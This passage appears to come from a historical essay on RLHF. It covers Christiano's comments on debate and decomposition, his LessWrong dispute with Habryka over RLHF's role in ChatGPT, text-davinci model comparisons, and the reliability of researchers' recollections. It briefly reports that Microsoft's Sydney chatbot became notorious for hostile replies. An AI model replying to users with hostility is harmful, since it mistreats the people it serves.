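In a comment, Christiano accepts a version of the argument about the methods that were meant to come after RLHF, and calls it the most compelling argument against the impact of his work. These methods were debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a human judge, and decomposition, in which AI systems help a person with parts of a task that is too hard to judge as a whole. According to this argument, the methods mostly didn't work well with GPT-3 and seem to have started working only with later models, so researchers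 could have waited until others took them up.

He had expected these methods to show interesting results with models the size of Curie, a GPT-3 model with about 7 billion parameters, and says he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He doesn't say whether he means parameters or computing power. A hundred times Curie's parameters would be about 700 billion, four times as many as the full GPT-3 had, but a model trained with a hundred times the computing power could be much smaller if it was trained on more text.

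This claim about a capability threshold comes from someone who had tried to build the methods, and it goes against his own interest, which makes it more believable. It shouldn't be extended to RLHF, because summarisation with feedback had worked at 1.3 billion parameters, below the size of Curie. Debate and decomposition are harder for a model, which has to produce useful arguments or solve parts of a problem for someone else, so it makes sense that they would need a stronger one.

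Christiano gives several reasons why the early RLHF work was still worth doing. He argues that researchers find it hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems until someone has implemented the basic solution and seen where it fails. Building a system also gives them practical skill. Debate and related proposals use the same main component as RLHF, a reward learned from an expensive judge. He adds that much of the earlier alignment research was only necessary if RLHF needed an impossible amount of feedback, and that learning this wasn't the case helped researchers decide what to work on.

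A commenter objected that the work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters," and he thinks most research has its effect this way. He also wanted to give people a clean and flexible method before they settled on cruder ones.

The strongest of these replies is the one about how much feedback RLHF needs, because only an experiment could answer that question and few people expected the answer. The case for moving on sooner to the next methods is weaker, since Christiano himself says those methods then had to wait for better models. He also says his team discussed at the time the possibility that later models might predict human judgments well enough that nobody would need to collect new ones. If so, some of the effort that went into gathering comparisons efficiently would matter less as models improved.

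### The dispute over ChatGPT

In his January 2023 post, published two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially because imitation learning (supervised fine-tuning on good examples) works nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared, found this baffling. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success.

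Christiano answered that ChatGPT and GPT-3 differed in more important ways. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users, while GPT-3 was mainly a tool for developers. ChatGPT was also much easier to try, and the public hadn't noticed how far language models had come. He thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

Habryka doubted that anyone could easily write such conversations. He argued that RLHF lets a developer aim at a wider range of goals, including keeping a chatbot from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, replied that written examples give a developer finer control, although he conceded that supervised fine-tuning works less well. He offered the pretrained-prior explanation for the problems with earlier chatbots, which he attributed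 mainly to underlying models far weaker than GPT-3.5, the improved model behind ChatGPT.

Both sides looked for evidence in two models that OpenAI had sold to developers, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which text-davinci-003, trained with reinforcement learning, was only modestly better than text-davinci-002, which had supervised fine-tuning. One commenter who used the models most days said the large improvement had come earlier, between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Another had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and thought ChatGPT was much better on the day it came out.

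Two details in the thread make these comparisons hard to interpret. Both newer models started from GPT-3.5, so the jump from the original GPT-3 combines a better base model with better tuning. And according to a commenter who cited OpenAI's documentation, the supervised training of text-davinci-002 used the model's own outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, which is already a way of learning from human feedback. Comparing it with text-davinci-003 can therefore suggest what a reward model and reinforcement learning add, but not how well a model would do without people's judgments. OpenAI may also have trained the two on different data.

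Habryka returned to the thread after Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies. Relying on another writer's guess that Microsoft had used supervised training without RLHF, he argued that Sydney showed how much worse the product was without it. A commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just done the supervised training badly. The commenter noted that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had gone through reinforcement learning. Habryka found this plausible but remained sceptical, and offered to bet that more supervised training alone would leave Sydney with much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

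One participant suggested that the two kinds of training differ modestly in how often they produce good responses but more in how well they prevent bad ones. This is a reasonable guess, because people comparing responses can mark one down, while an example only gives the model something to imitate. It would explain why Christiano saw small differences on ordinary tasks and Habryka saw large ones in public use, where people deliberately provoked the chatbots.

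Labellers clearly preferred InstructGPT to its supervised counterpart. This is better-controlled evidence than anything in the thread, and it shows Habryka was right that feedback mattered. But it doesn't show how many people would have used a free chatbot that was somewhat worse. ChatGPT's popularity can't show this either, because its interface, price and base model all changed at once.

Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about whether anyone else would have developed RLHF. Habryka pointed out that, among other labs focused on making AI more capable, only Anthropic had set up its own RLHF training, and many of the same people worked there. Christiano cited John Schulman, who led the team that developed ChatGPT, as Manke of UC Berkeley also reports. Christiano said Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, had moved to language models because of GPT-3's success and would probably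 have tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too and might have stayed away if he had thought RLHF would speed up commercial use.

### Later memories and earlier papers

Amodei, Christiano, Irving and Radford co-wrote the 2019 paper on GPT-2, in which they attributed the poor summaries to the quality of the labels and did not conclude that the model was too small. Amodei and Olah also co-wrote the 2022 study by Bai and colleagues, who found that much smaller assistants improved with feedback but warned against judging large models by small ones. The researchers may have believed in 2019 that they needed larger models and left this out of the paper because their experiment couldn't show it. But where the recollection and the paper differ on the cause of the failure, the paper deserves more weight, because the researchers wrote it with the summaries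 and labels in front of them.

The speakers also had reasons to prefer certain explanations. TIME calls Christiano one of the principal architects of RLHF, and he was responding to the criticism that it had sped up dangerous technology. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. That guess would look too low if RLHF had been essential to ChatGPT. Amodei was speaking in his own company's video, and his explanation gives a safety reason for building ever larger models, which is also Anthropic's business. Both men could still be right, and Amodei's remark sounds unrehearsed.

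Unpublished failures are harder to allow for. The LSTM prototype became known only because Christiano mentioned it in passing more than five years later, and other teams probably abandoned similar attempts without mentioning them. If most of those attempts used weak models, the published papers make feedback look more effective on small models than it was. Teams may also have dropped attempts on large models that failed because of bad labels or programming mistakes, and leaving those out would make large models look more reliable than they were.
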